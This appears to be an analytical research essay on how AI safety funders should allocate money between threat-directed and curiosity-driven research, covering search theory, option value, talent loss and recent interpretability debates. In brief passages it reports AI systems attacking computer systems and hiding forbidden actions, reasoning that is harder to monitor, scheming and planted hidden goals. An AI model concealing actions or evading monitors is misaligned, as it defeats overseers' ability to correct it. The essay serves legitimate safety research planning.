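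The remaining condition, that a model may generalise from its safety training in a dangerous way, threatens six of the seven techniques. The exception is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals, though it would probably be less capable than its competitors. The case for including research on how training generalises in the portfolio is therefore stronger than the case for including undirected research in general.

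The comparison is based on two researchers' judgements, which they call exploratory, and it covers whether defences work rather than whether teams discover failure modes. Its main recommendation is to favour techniques whose weaknesses differ from those of the leading ones, and threat-directed researchers can do this without any undirected research.

#### Spillover can reverse the result

In the example, undirected research leads by only 0.4 points. If there is no repair lag and threat-directed research has no capability spillover, a spillover s of about 2.6% from undirected research would eliminate that lead. This limit is much stricter than the 20% in the earlier example because undirected research now has to do more good than the alternative use of the money, not just more good than harm.

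### When to try the long shot first

A funder who supports projects one after another also has to decide which to try first. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved this problem for cases where only the best result is useful. In his example, an organisation wants a cheaper way to make a product and can develop either of two technologies, alpha and omega.

| | Alpha | Omega |
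|---|---|---|
| Cost of research | 15 | 20 |
| Time needed | 1 period | 2 periods |
| Possible saving | 100 or 55, equally likely | 240 with a 20% chance, otherwise 0 |
| Expected value alone, with 10% interest per period | 55.5 | 19.7 |

Alpha is cheaper, faster, safer and better on average, so the organisation should choose it if it can develop only one technology. But if it can try both in turn, it should start with omega, which raises the plan's expected value from 55.9 to 56.3. If omega succeeds, the organisation doesn't need to pay for alpha, and if omega fails, it can still develop alpha. The survey *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) explains that trying the riskier option first gives the searcher more information about what to do next.

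Weitzman's general rule gives each project a reservation price, which is the guaranteed reward that would make the searcher indifferent between accepting it and trying the project. The searcher tries the project with the highest reservation price first and stops when the best result so far is worth more than the reservation price of every untried project. For a project that either succeeds or fails, with no interest to consider,

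reservation price = reward for success − cost / chance of success

The reservation price also equals the expected net gain divided by the chance of success. If two projects each have an expected net gain of 10, but one has a 50% chance of success and the other 10%, their reservation prices are 20 and 100. The searcher tries the less likely project first, even without a preference for risk.

The rule rarely supports funding undirected research before anything else. If several projects are looking for the same failure mode, success has the same value for all of them, so under the rule the one with the highest chance of success per dollar comes first, and being a long shot is no advantage.

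Weitzman also assumed that projects run one at a time, that the outcome of one reveals nothing about the others, and that there is no deadline. A safety funder can run projects at the same time and benefits from every failure mode the projects reveal. It also faces a deadline, the danger date, and Weitzman expected a deadline to shift the best plan towards less risky projects.

The rule is more useful when several methods could do the same job, such as detecting deception, and developers will adopt only the best. Even then, the order may matter little. In Weitzman's example, starting with the wrong technology lowers the expected payoff by 0.4, while choosing the wrong technology when only one can be funded lowers it by about 36. A funder should therefore decide which projects are worth supporting before deciding their order.

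He also thought a project could be worth trying early if its result would reveal how promising several others are, although he found no simple rule for how much this should count. One example might be a study of whether small models' behaviour predicts that of large ones, because many other projects depend on the answer.

### When diversification excuses weak projects

Krakovna considered a line of research worthwhile if it helped cover the range of reasonable assumptions about future AI. Her example was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose work was controversial but rested on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring.

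On its own, this test is too lenient, because a project can be unlike all the others and still find nothing. In the example with easy and hard failure modes, a completely original project with u = 0.001 would add only 0.04 points, while more of the usual threat-directed work would add 1.5. Krakovna also mentioned a lottery among proposals that had passed a quality check. The check would keep out the weakest projects, and the lottery would prevent reviewers with similar tastes from choosing only the kinds of work they already like.

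*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) argues that mechanistic interpretability has received too much money for what it has achieved. The field tries to explain a network's behaviour by working out what its individual parts do. The article, published in AI Frontiers, calls the returns from more than a decade of this work "roughly nonexistent". In one of its examples, researchers spent months finding the parts of a large DeepMind model involved in a single task, and those parts performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott would give the field fewer resources, in line with its record, but would not end all exploration.

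The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 four months later showed that "nonexistent" is too strong for interpretability as a whole. But the audit fits their more specific view fairly well, because steering is close to the representation engineering they recommend.

An earlier series of essays that Hendrycks co-wrote recommended spreading AI safety research across several approaches. The two positions are compatible because diversification can justify some funding for an approach without justifying its current share, and the essays also warned against funding ideas unconnected to the problem.

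*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* objects that most mechanistic interpretability isn't aimed at being useful now. This objection can't be decisive against undirected research, because the reason to include such research in a portfolio is that it may find things nobody was aiming for. Evidence that it rarely finds such things would count against including it.

Software engineers have had a similar dispute about whether to build several different versions of a critical program or put the same effort into one. Popov and Strigini point out in *Reliability of Diverse Systems* that opponents of multiple versions think better engineering of a single version would achieve as much, while supporters call that unproven. They add that the two sides can't settle the question rationally without agreeing on how to estimate the benefit in a given case.

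A programme's record can provide part of that estimate for undirected research. Suppose its supporters believe that it finds each hard failure mode at a rate of 0.05 per year. If only one such failure mode exists, the programme has a 78% chance of finding nothing in five years, so an empty record means little. If ten exist, that chance falls to 8%. Supporters who say that hard failure modes are common should therefore expect some discoveries within a few years and lower their estimate of u if none appear.

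## Pricing the option to keep undirected research alive

An undirected research programme that has found nothing for several years may still be worth keeping for a while if restarting it would be slow. Threat-directed research could be missing something important, and a funder that had closed its undirected team would then have to rebuild one as the danger date approached. Option value is the value of keeping the option to continue undirected research open until the funder knows more.

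### Why an open choice has a price

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. In the simplest version, a landowner must choose whether to develop wild land now or leave it alone. Development is permanent, but an owner who waits can still develop the land later. Nobody yet knows how valuable the wilderness will be, but the owner will find out before deciding again.

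Suppose that in the second period developed land will be worth 60, and wilderness will be worth either 100 or 0 with equal chances. An owner who goes by averages compares 60 with 50 and chooses development. An owner who waits for the answer keeps the wilderness if it is worth 100 and develops it otherwise, which averages 80. The difference of 20 is the option value:

option value = average of the best choice in each case − best of the averages

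Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that this option value can never be negative, because the owner can always ignore the new information and decide using the averages. The result doesn't depend on risk aversion, so a funder who only wants to prevent as much harm as possible should count it too. But waiting delays income, so if developing the land one period sooner brings in more than 20, the owner should go ahead.

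Dixit and Pindyck applied similar reasoning to businesses in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), and Fisher showed that the simplest forms of the two theories are mathematically equivalent. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives an example. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 now, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability. At 10% interest, building the factory today is worth $300 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386 on average, so the flexibility is worth $86. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because the income lost by waiting a year would outweigh the benefit.

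OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists three conditions for this kind of value, and it disappears if any of them is missing:

- The future must be uncertain. If the wilderness were certain to be worth 50, the owner would develop the land in any case. Likewise, a funder who is sure that threat-directed research will be enough gains nothing by keeping another team ready.
- The decision-maker must learn something in time to use it. An owner who still knows nothing at the second decision will go by the averages and get 60. A funder is in the same position if the first sign of a gap in threat-directed research is the disaster itself.
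- Reversal must be slow or costly. If the owner could restore the wilderness overnight, developing it now would close off nothing. If a funder could hire an equally good team in a month, it could safely close the present one.

The third condition applies to starting a team as well as closing one. Pindyck notes that hiring and training are partly irreversible, which is a reason to wait before starting something new. He also describes companies that built copper mines in the 1970s and kept them open in the mid-1980s, when the real price of copper was at its lowest since the Great Depression. Closing a mine and reopening it later would have been expensive. Similarly, a funder might reasonably keep a team that it would not start from scratch.

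A funder can sometimes spend money to learn something instead of waiting. In a variation on Pindyck's example, the factory costs $1,200 and the firm can build it only this year. Building it without knowing next year's price loses $100 on average. But if the firm can first spend $50 on research that reveals that price, it will build only if the price is going to rise, and it gains $150 on average after the cost of the research. Similarly, a small undirected study can be worth funding if its result would decide whether a much larger programme goes ahead.

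### What a closed team takes with it

A team's papers leave out much of what its members know, such as which experiments fail for uninteresting reasons and which settings make a difficult experiment work. When a team closes, it also stops maintaining its software and training students. People who can recognise an anomaly may be the hardest to replace. Betley's team discovered emergent misalignment because its members thought a model's low rating of its own values was worth investigating.

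Even a short interruption in funding can drive people away. The US National Institutes of Health usually funds a project for four or five years at a time, and the money sometimes arrives late even after the agency has agreed to renew a grant. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) compared laboratories that waited more than 30 days with laboratories whose money came on time. In laboratories with only one such grant, a gap raised the chance that a member stopped working in the United States by 3 percentage points, or about 40%. The effect lasted at least five years. It was 6.1 points for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, but the team found no effect on faculty employment.

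These figures also mean that most people stayed employed, so such a gap weakens a team without destroying it. Laboratories with more than one of these grants showed no effect. A modest second source of money may therefore be enough to keep a team together, and would cost a safety funder much less than funding the team in full.

Longer cuts do more damage. *Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) studies the US Defense Department's funding of university research, which fell by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s and never fully recovered. Young scientists who had relied on this funding were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and universities trained fewer PhDs. In the fields most exposed to the cuts, defence patents that drew on science increased at first, then declined for a long time. A funder that closed an undirected team might likewise get more applied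 results for a few years, as the team's members moved to applied work, before the shortage of new researchers took effect. The episode doesn't show how quickly a field recovers once its funding is fully restored, because the Defense Department's funding was never fully restored.

The First World War is more informative about recovery. Before the war, a leading German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach Harvard's library, but by 1917 it took about 500. Allied scientists then boycotted colleagues from Germany and its wartime allies until 1926. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, compared scientists who had relied on the best research from the enemy side with those who had relied on research from their own country. American biochemists, who had depended heavily on German work, published about a third fewer papers after 1914 relative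 to American biologists. Scientists cut off from the research they had relied on still had not caught up by 1930.

These scientists had kept their jobs, which suggests that a team can decline even while someone pays its salaries. If AI companies stopped publishing what they learn about their models, an outside team that a funder was keeping in reserve could fall behind in the same way.

People seem harder to replace than buildings. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) used the Nazi dismissal of scientists and the bombing of universities to compare the effects of losing each. Losing 10% of a department's human capital reduced output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the loss persisted, while losing 10% of its physical capital reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. But *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (Max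 Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 2021) summarises a more recent study of laboratory fires, floods and explosions, which found a lasting fall in output among scientists who lost specialised equipment. An AI team can easily rent new computers, but its custom software is more like specialised equipment, so a funder that closes a team should at least pay someone to document and publish the code.

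Coronavirus research is the best evidence against the need to keep a field active in advance. According to *One-year in*, a study of the pandemic literature, about 22,000 researchers had worked on coronaviruses before the pandemic, and more than 156,000 people published on COVID-19 in 2020. *Scientometric trends for coronaviruses and other emerging viral infections* shows that interest had dropped sharply after each earlier outbreak, yet money and an obvious need brought in over 130,000 newcomers within a year.

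That count doesn't show how much sooner a larger standing field would have produced the same results, or how much the newcomers depended on the original 22,000. Everyone also notices a pandemic, whereas only specialists might notice a gap in safety research. Still, the count is a reason not to assume that a closed field takes a decade to return. Physicists and mathematicians could move into AI research quickly if they had a good enough reason.

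A team can also start losing people before anyone closes it. Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026), in *Before the Exodus*, surveyed 916 young biomedical scientists soon after the US government began changing its science funding in 2025. Barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, 22 percentage points fewer than six months earlier. These are intentions, and some respondents will stay after all. But a funder that renews a team for a few months at a time may lose the people it is paying to keep.

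### A worked example

None of this evidence shows how long it would take to rebuild an AI research team after it has been shut down, so the figure of three years in the example below is an assumption. The other numbers are also illustrative, and the units of benefit are arbitrary.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that within two years, and before the danger arrives, threat-directed research proves to be missing something important. A team that was ready to work on the problem would then be worth 100. If the funder has closed the team, rebuilding it takes three years. At the capability rate c = 0.25, the chance that the danger date passes in that time is 1 − exp(−0.75), or 53%, so the funder loses 53 of the 100 on average. Before anyone knows whether the team will be needed,

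value of keeping the team = 0.2 × 53 = 10.6

If keeping the team for the two years costs 6, the option is worth buying. It would break even at an 11.4% chance of needing them.

The cost of 6 is the good that the same money would do in threat-directed research, minus the value of what the team discovers in the meantime. If a team's ordinary findings already justify its grant, keeping it costs nothing, and the funder doesn't need an option argument to fund it.

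The answer depends heavily on how long rebuilding takes.

| Rebuilding time | Average loss if the team is needed | Value of keeping the team |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 | 2.4 |
| 17 months | 30 | 6.0 |
| 3 years | 53 | 10.6 |
| 5 years | 71 | 14.3 |

Keeping the team is worthwhile only if rebuilding it would take more than about 17 months. If AI researchers cut that time to six months, keeping the team is worth only 2.4, which is not enough.

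A slower danger also makes the option worth less. At c = 0.1 there is usually time to rebuild the team, and the option's value drops to 5.2. With a faster danger, the funder would lose more of the team's value by having to rebuild (93% at c = 0.9), but even a ready team would have less time to produce a defence. If producing one takes a year, a team worth 100 at c = 0.25 is worth only about 52 at c = 0.9, and the option is worth 9.7.

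Either of two further corrections can reverse the result. First, another funder may keep a similar team going, as the Simons Foundation already does for the physics of learning. If the chance of that is above 43%, the safety funder's own contribution is worth less than 6. Second, somebody has to notice the gap. If the 20% includes all such gaps but only half come to light before they do harm, the option's value falls to 5.3. This correction matters most for deception, which tests can easily miss.

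### How an option becomes an excuse

Supporters of almost any research programme can claim that it might be needed one day. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, explain why such claims are hard to refute. A company can show that a technology works by making it work, but a failed trial doesn't prove that the technology would also fail with more time or in a different market. Research projects also usually lack the expiry date and visible price of an option on a company's shares. At one firm, managers had a "death row" of projects that everyone agreed should end but that repeatedly escaped cancellation.

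Adner and Levinthal also point to a conflict of interest between executives and project staff. An executive with 20 projects can drop one without much regret. The people working on it know less about the alternatives and have their careers tied to it. Their dedication makes them good at the job but also bad judges of when to stop.

A funder can partly guard against supporting too many programmes by dividing the chance of being needed among them. Suppose there is a 20% chance that threat-directed research is missing something, and two undirected programmes are equally likely to be the one that could supply it. Each then has a 10% chance of being needed and is worth 5.3, less than the cost of 6. With ten such programmes, each is worth 1.1. A funder that accepts a separate 20% claim from every applicant is probably counting the same gap many times.

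A smaller team is a compromise, but it may not be able to expand quickly when needed. Suppose a core of two or three people costs 2. If it reduces the rebuilding time from three years to 18 months, it is worth 4.3, which is more than it costs. If it reduces the time only to two and a half years, because its members are too busy or too specialised to train others, it is worth just 1.3. The core has to save at least nine months to cover its cost. A funder could ask how many new researchers the core trained last year and how long they took to become useful.

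Threat-directed teams may also preserve the same skills. Many of them already use steering and sparse autoencoders, so a funder that closed a general interpretability group might be able to assemble another from their staff within months. Their skills probably overlap less with mathematical learning theory. A funder could ask the leader of a threat-directed team how long it would take to reproduce the undirected team's last important result. If the answer is well under 17 months, the example gives no reason to keep a separate team, although borrowing staff in an emergency would slow the searches they had been working on.

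### Three tests

Adner and Levinthal recommend fixing a project's scope, milestones and deadline in advance. They acknowledge that this can waste unplanned discoveries, a loss that is especially serious in undirected research. A funder can avoid much of this waste by being strict about the budget and dates but letting the team choose its questions.

The first is a named trigger, an event that outsiders could recognise and that either happens by a set date or doesn't. For example, the trigger could be that a defence works on small models but fails on a large one, and threat-directed teams can't explain why within three months. "In case we need it" is too vague to qualify. Somebody outside the undirected team should decide whether the trigger has occurred.

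The funder also needs to specify what the team would do once the trigger occurs. In this case, the team might study how the defence changed the large model's training and predict which other defences would fail in the same way. To do this, it would need access to the model's weights, and the funder would need money in reserve to expand the work.

Finally, the funder must know the cost, including what the money could have done elsewhere. If the deadline passes and the trigger hasn't occurred, the funder should estimate the chance again from scratch and renew the grant only if the option is still worth its price. The team's unexpected discoveries already count in its favour through u or m, so they shouldn't also raise the option's value.

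A group that studies how training generalises could plausibly pass all three tests. Research on why neural networks represent the months as a circle would fail the second test, because nobody can yet say what a safety team would do with it in an emergency.

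## Setting the undirected share and checking the results

Suppose a theory group asks a safety funder to pay for a study of how training shapes what a model learns. Reviewers guess that the group would find a given failure mode at a rate of u = 0.05 per year and speed up threat-directed research by 5% (m = 0.05) and capabilities by 2% (s = 0.02). The other values stay at d = 0.5, c = 0.25 and a repair lag L of one year. All these numbers are illustrative.

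### One proposal from start to finish

1. Without the grant, the chance of a defence in time is exp(−cL) × d/(d + c), or 51.9%.
2. With the grant, the two kinds of research together find the failure mode at the rate d(1 + m) + u = 0.575.
3. The danger date now arrives at the rate c(1 + s) = 0.255.
4. The chance of a defence in time becomes exp(−0.255) × 0.575/(0.575 + 0.255), or 53.7%.
5. To get the same result from threat-directed research alone, the funder would have to raise d from 0.5 to about 0.555, an increase of 11%.

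Of every 100 such failure modes, the grant therefore leads to a timely defence against fewer than two more. On average, it brings discovery forward by about three months and the danger date forward by about one month.

| Effect | Change in the chance of a defence in time |
|---|---|
| Direct discoveries alone | +1.6 points |
| Search aid alone | +0.8 points |
| Both together | +2.4 points |
| Capability spillover | −0.6 points |
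| Net gain | +1.8 points |

Without the spillover, the grant would be worth as much as a 15% rise in d. A spillover of only 2% reduces the benefit by a quarter.

The last step matters most to the funder because it measures the proposal's value in the same units as its competitors'. If a threat-directed project asking for the same money would raise d by 20%, the funder should choose that project, but if it would raise d by 5%, the theory group is the better choice.

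The funder can convert every proposal into an equivalent rise in d, divide by the cost, and fund the proposals with the highest ratios until the money runs out, repeating the calculation as grants change the rates. These choices determine the undirected share, so the funder doesn't need to fix it in advance.

### Which inputs reverse the choice

Suppose the competing project would raise d by 10% with no spillover. It would then gain 1.6 points, only 0.14 less than the theory group. Changing any one of these inputs reverses the choice.

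| Input | Value used | The threat-directed project wins if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in d from the competing project | 10% | above 10.9% |
| u | 0.05 | below 0.045 |
| m | 5% | below 4% |
| s | 2% | above 2.5% |
| L | 1 year | above about 18 months |
| c | 0.25 | above about 0.68 |
| d | 0.5 | above about 0.55 |

Reviewers can't tell a spillover of 2% from one of 2.5%, so the two proposals are effectively tied, and the funder might as well choose the stronger team. Realistic uncertainty is much wider than this. The theory group gains 0.1 points if u and m are 0.02 and the spillover is 3%, but 4.0 points if u and m are 0.1 and the spillover is 1%.

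The most useful input to investigate is d, the rate at which threat-directed research finds a failure mode, because it differs so much between failure modes. At d = 0.05, the theory group gains 9.2 points and the competing project gains 1.1. At d = 1, close to the estimate for emergent misalignment, they gain 0.6 and 1.2 points respectively. Reviewers may therefore learn more by asking which failure modes a proposal could help with than by arguing over its average discovery rate.

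They should also ask how many failure modes the theory group could help with. The spillover hastens every danger, and does 0.6 points of harm on each one the group does nothing about. The grant does more good than harm only if the group helps with more than about a quarter of all failure modes, weighted by the harm they would do.

### Two laboratories change course

AI companies face a similar decision when they assign their own researchers. Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to aim to reverse-engineer networks as completely as possible. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that the team had given up this aim and would work directly on obstacles to safe advanced AI.

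The team now judges most projects by a proxy task, a test that researchers can run on today's models and that bears on a goal they can't yet test. If the goal is to catch a future model that hides its intentions, the proxy task might be to find a hidden goal that another team has planted in a current model. A proxy task can also be to predict how a model will respond to a change. Before adopting one, researchers should ask whether success would convince them that they had made progress.

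The team made the move partly because sparse autoencoders had disappointed its researchers, while simple steering had helped rescue the safety audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team also saw that the field's useful results had come from very incomplete understanding, and that near-complete understanding was still far off. Meanwhile, models had begun to behave in worrying ways that researchers could study directly.

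Proxy tasks can mislead too. A lie detector that catches only models that write down their plan to lie would score perfectly on some tests but miss serious deception. A team that must beat simpler methods on every task may also drop work that teaches it something true about models but doesn't improve any score.

The DeepMind team allowed curiosity-driven research within limits. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recommended starting somewhere likely to be fruitful and then exploring freely for a fixed time. His team had been reading records of Gemini 3's training, which contained a lot of strange behaviour. The written announcement sets an ambitious target of two weeks for deciding whether a direction is working. When the time is up, researchers should look for a proxy task that their insight helps with, even if they choose the task after the fact. If they can't find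 one, they may extend the time once. Research with slower experiments, such as designing new architectures, gets longer.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which carried out the Sonnet 4.5 audit, worked more loosely. Lindsey found objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research, and was wary of focusing on them. Nanda and colleagues thought the team's record justified this freedom but did not expect it to be justified for most researchers.

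A year later, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had also changed direction. The team had long tried to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts, but over the past year it had moved towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It will also continue basic science on how models think and how they generalise from training.

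One of Lindsey's reasons is that reading what a model writes may become a less reliable way to supervise it. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that read a model's internal activity could make up for this. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, and interpretability is well suited to answering that question.

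The choice also reflects which methods have worked. Researchers have found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but methods that translate internal activity into ordinary text have made enough progress for Anthropic to build monitors on them. The team doesn't yet consider these monitors reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

The model shows why a laboratory that expects fast progress would shorten its horizon. The table gives the chance that work pays off before the danger date.

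| Time until the work pays off | c = 0.25 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 88% | 64% |
| 18 months | 69% | 26% |
| 5 years | 29% | 1% |

If c is 0.9, work that takes five years has to be more than 50 times as valuable as work that takes six months, because the five-year work will almost always be too late. If c is 0.25, it only has to be about three times as valuable.

An outside funder shouldn't simply copy these decisions. Researchers at DeepMind and Anthropic have an advantage over university groups in applied work because they can study their companies' newest models and training records and have urgent incidents to investigate. Also, when two large teams leave a line of research, anyone who continues it is less likely to duplicate someone else's work, which increases the expected time gained. But both teams knew the research well and had good reasons to want it to succeed, so their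 departure is evidence that its discovery rate u is lower than its supporters hoped.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming (secretly pursuing goals their developers did not intend), moved in nearly the opposite direction. It announced in *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) that testing current models had become its second priority, because those tests can't show what the next generation will do. Its first priority is now a "Science of Scheming", which studies how trends such as longer training tasks will shape future models. This work is still threat-directed because it starts from scheming, so a funder can move towards basic questions while still addressing a named danger.

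### Ngo's objection

In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Richard Ngo criticised the reasoning behind DeepMind's decision. He argued that asking how research will have an impact, or whether it will pay off within ten years, steers people away from important science. He thought it nearly impossible to explain in advance how the biggest breakthroughs will have an impact. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before inventing their theories, how mechanics or evolution would change the world.

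Ngo then widened the complaint to AI safety as a whole. Much of the field, he wrote, had stopped trying to solve AI misalignment and was instead producing tests, forecasts and alarming demonstrations to persuade politicians. He later separated two criticisms he had run together, one of people who had stopped trying to make models more aligned and another of people who were still trying, but with engineering methods rather than scientific ones. He considered an approach scientific if it might explain something fundamental about intelligence and if, supposing it worked, researchers could know in advance that it would.

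Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that most progress in the world comes from the kind of work Ngo was criticising. He wanted Ngo to acknowledge that some people expect such work to reduce the risk substantially, and that many don't believe survival depends on understanding intelligence from first principles. He also pointed out that Ngo's "engineering" included much of what most people would call science. Another participant agreed with Shah and did not expect anything to "solve" alignment, but thought a radically new theory might reduce the risk far more or waste a lot of time. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose future scenarios were on Ngo's list of modest efforts, objected that his plans were meant to solve nearly all the problems.

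Ngo and Shah disagreed most clearly about how to treat work that could backfire. Ngo thought that research without a principled basis could easily do harm, and that only interpretability and the mathematical study of agents seemed robustly good. Shah accepted that any part of the field had at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but still expected the field's work to do substantial good on average. A funder that wants to prevent as much harm as possible should side with Shah, because it should weigh possible harm by its probability rather than avoid every project that might cause some.

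Ngo's argument about breakthroughs is harder to answer. If nobody can say in advance what a theory will be good for, a funder that demands an answer will reject the best proposals along with the worst. One participant in the discussion quoted Patrick Collison, a co-founder of Stripe, who doubted that a quantitative method for choosing good deeds would have led David Hume to write *A Treatise of Human Nature*.

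Newton's and Darwin's theories were important, but that doesn't show how much sooner the world got them. Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at natural selection independently in 1858, before Darwin had published the idea, so without Darwin the world would not have waited long for it. A funder who looks only at famous theories also misses the many curious people whose work led nowhere. Even a theory as good as Newton's would be of little use to a safety funder if its first application came after the danger date.

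The objection does show that a funder shouldn't value an open-ended project by what its applicants say about future uses. The funder can estimate u for a group of similar projects from their record, without knowing which one will succeed or how. Nanda and colleagues agree that pure curiosity may produce rare but very large successes, and that some fraction of the field should follow it. They argue only that too many researchers already do, because such work appeals to them, so the next researcher should probably do something more practical. A funder likewise has to decide whether its next grant should go to curiosity-driven work or to something more practical.

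Another commenter worried that curiosity had created the danger. The commenter said that curious people had driven AI forward for most of its history and that commercial motives had taken over only recently, and so would hesitate to encourage more people to follow their curiosity, even within AI safety. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had tried to understand thinking, and that deep learning researchers put this aim on hold to pursue scores that were easier to measure. He admitted that it is easy to fit such a history to one's own theory in hindsight.

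Both accounts may be partly right, and the valuation can include the worry through the spillover, s. If the theory group's spillover is 5% instead of 2%, its net gain drops from 1.8 points to 0.9, which a 5% rise in d would match. If the spillover is above about 8%, the grant does net harm.

### A question that reopened

In October 2026 an essay challenged one of the reasons for giving up on understanding neural networks completely. Networks are made of simple units called neurons, and early researchers hoped that each neuron would have a recognisable job, but many seemed not to. The most famous example, a neuron in the image model InceptionV1, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

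The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts to store than neurons puts unrelated concepts in the same neurons, in combinations that rarely interfere with each other. If so, researchers learn very little by looking at one neuron at a time. They first have to train a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts.

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability start-up Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others misread the evidence. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition. In it, a car detector appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing the car feature there for later use. Cammarata now says that no later part of the network reads that combination, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second example.

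His main evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. In the original, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He kept the size and training data the same but added changes that other engineers had since developed to help deep networks learn. In the retrained network, 99% to 100% of those neurons were easy to interpret. He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. The smaller ones had broader neurons rather than neurons that mixed unrelated things. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car.

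He reports similar results for language models, counting each neuron's positive and negative directions separately. In a preliminary study of the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these directions had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

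Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to detect unrelated things began by detecting one thing and then extended to related ones. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the combination was arbitrary.

Critics doubt how much this changes. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch and did not think it made the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anybody understands less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because researchers could know what most neurons respond to without knowing how the billions of connections between them produce a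 decision.

In November, Cammarata's colleague Curt Tigges and co-authors published a technical companion. They tested a model that sends each piece of text to a few specialised parts, called experts. When they kept the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons (about 8%) in the chosen experts, the model's prediction error rose by 2.9%. If so few neurons matter at any moment, people might be able to interpret them.

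inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models, allowing the same increase in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, falling from 37.9% to 21.5% across Google's Gemma 3 family. But the number they needed went up, and the largest Gemma 3 model used about 20 times as many as the smallest. For somebody trying to follow a model's reasoning, the number matters more than the share.

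Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees with part of Cammarata's case. She does not expect superposition in the neurons, because the interference would create too much noise. She does expect something like it in the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer of a language model reads and adds to. If she is right, researchers can study neurons directly but will still have to untangle the residual stream.

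testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises the objection that matters most for safety. Researchers took up interpretability partly to explain harmful behaviour that appears in unexpected situations, and perhaps to predict it. Which prompts they use therefore matters. A neuron with one clear job on ordinary text might do something else on the rare input that makes a model misbehave.

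The debate shows that a question can reopen after most people have abandoned it. It is weaker evidence for paying a team to work on the question continuously. Cammarata had been pessimistic for years and returned to it with better tools, newer architectures and AI agents that can run experiments in bulk. Other groups could get the same tools, so the time gained may be only a year or two, though his memory of the original evidence probably helped him see what was wrong with it. The work has not yet revealed a failure mode.

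Cammarata's experience counts against applying short time limits too rigidly. He spent many months on neurons before he reached his conclusion. If a funder had insisted on a result within two weeks, with one extension, he would probably have had to stop, unless the funder had accepted an early finding, such as the retrained InceptionV1, as progress.

### What outside funders pay for

In 2025, Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder then called Open Philanthropy, put out a call for technical safety research with an unusually detailed list of what it wanted. It planned to spend $40 million across 21 areas, with substantially more available if the applications were good enough. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest. The call closed in April 2025, so it is evidence only of what the funder wanted then.

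It marked eight areas as favourites, all of which start from a danger or a practical task. Six concern jailbreaks, backdoors, models that pretend to be aligned, and similar misbehaviour. The seventh covers uses of interpretability on realistic problems, because researchers had found few cases where it beat methods that use only a model's outputs. The eighth, which is more theoretical, is estimating how often a model will do something terrible when this happens too rarely to measure by sampling.

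More basic research was eligible but not a favourite. This included simplified models that capture one aspect of deep learning, ways to find which concepts a network represents, and theory about why models generalise well or badly. The funder set a high bar for conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI and for designing more transparent architectures, where it wanted applicants to build a language model of at least moderate size.

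Some criteria were strict about which failures counted as useful. In the area on jailbreaks and unintended misbehaviour, proposals had to look for inputs that make a model competently pursue a bad goal rather than make an honest mistake, because the funder expected mistakes to become rarer as models improved. The funder was in effect estimating the time gained, since finding a failure mode early has little value if developers will soon remove it through their ordinary work.

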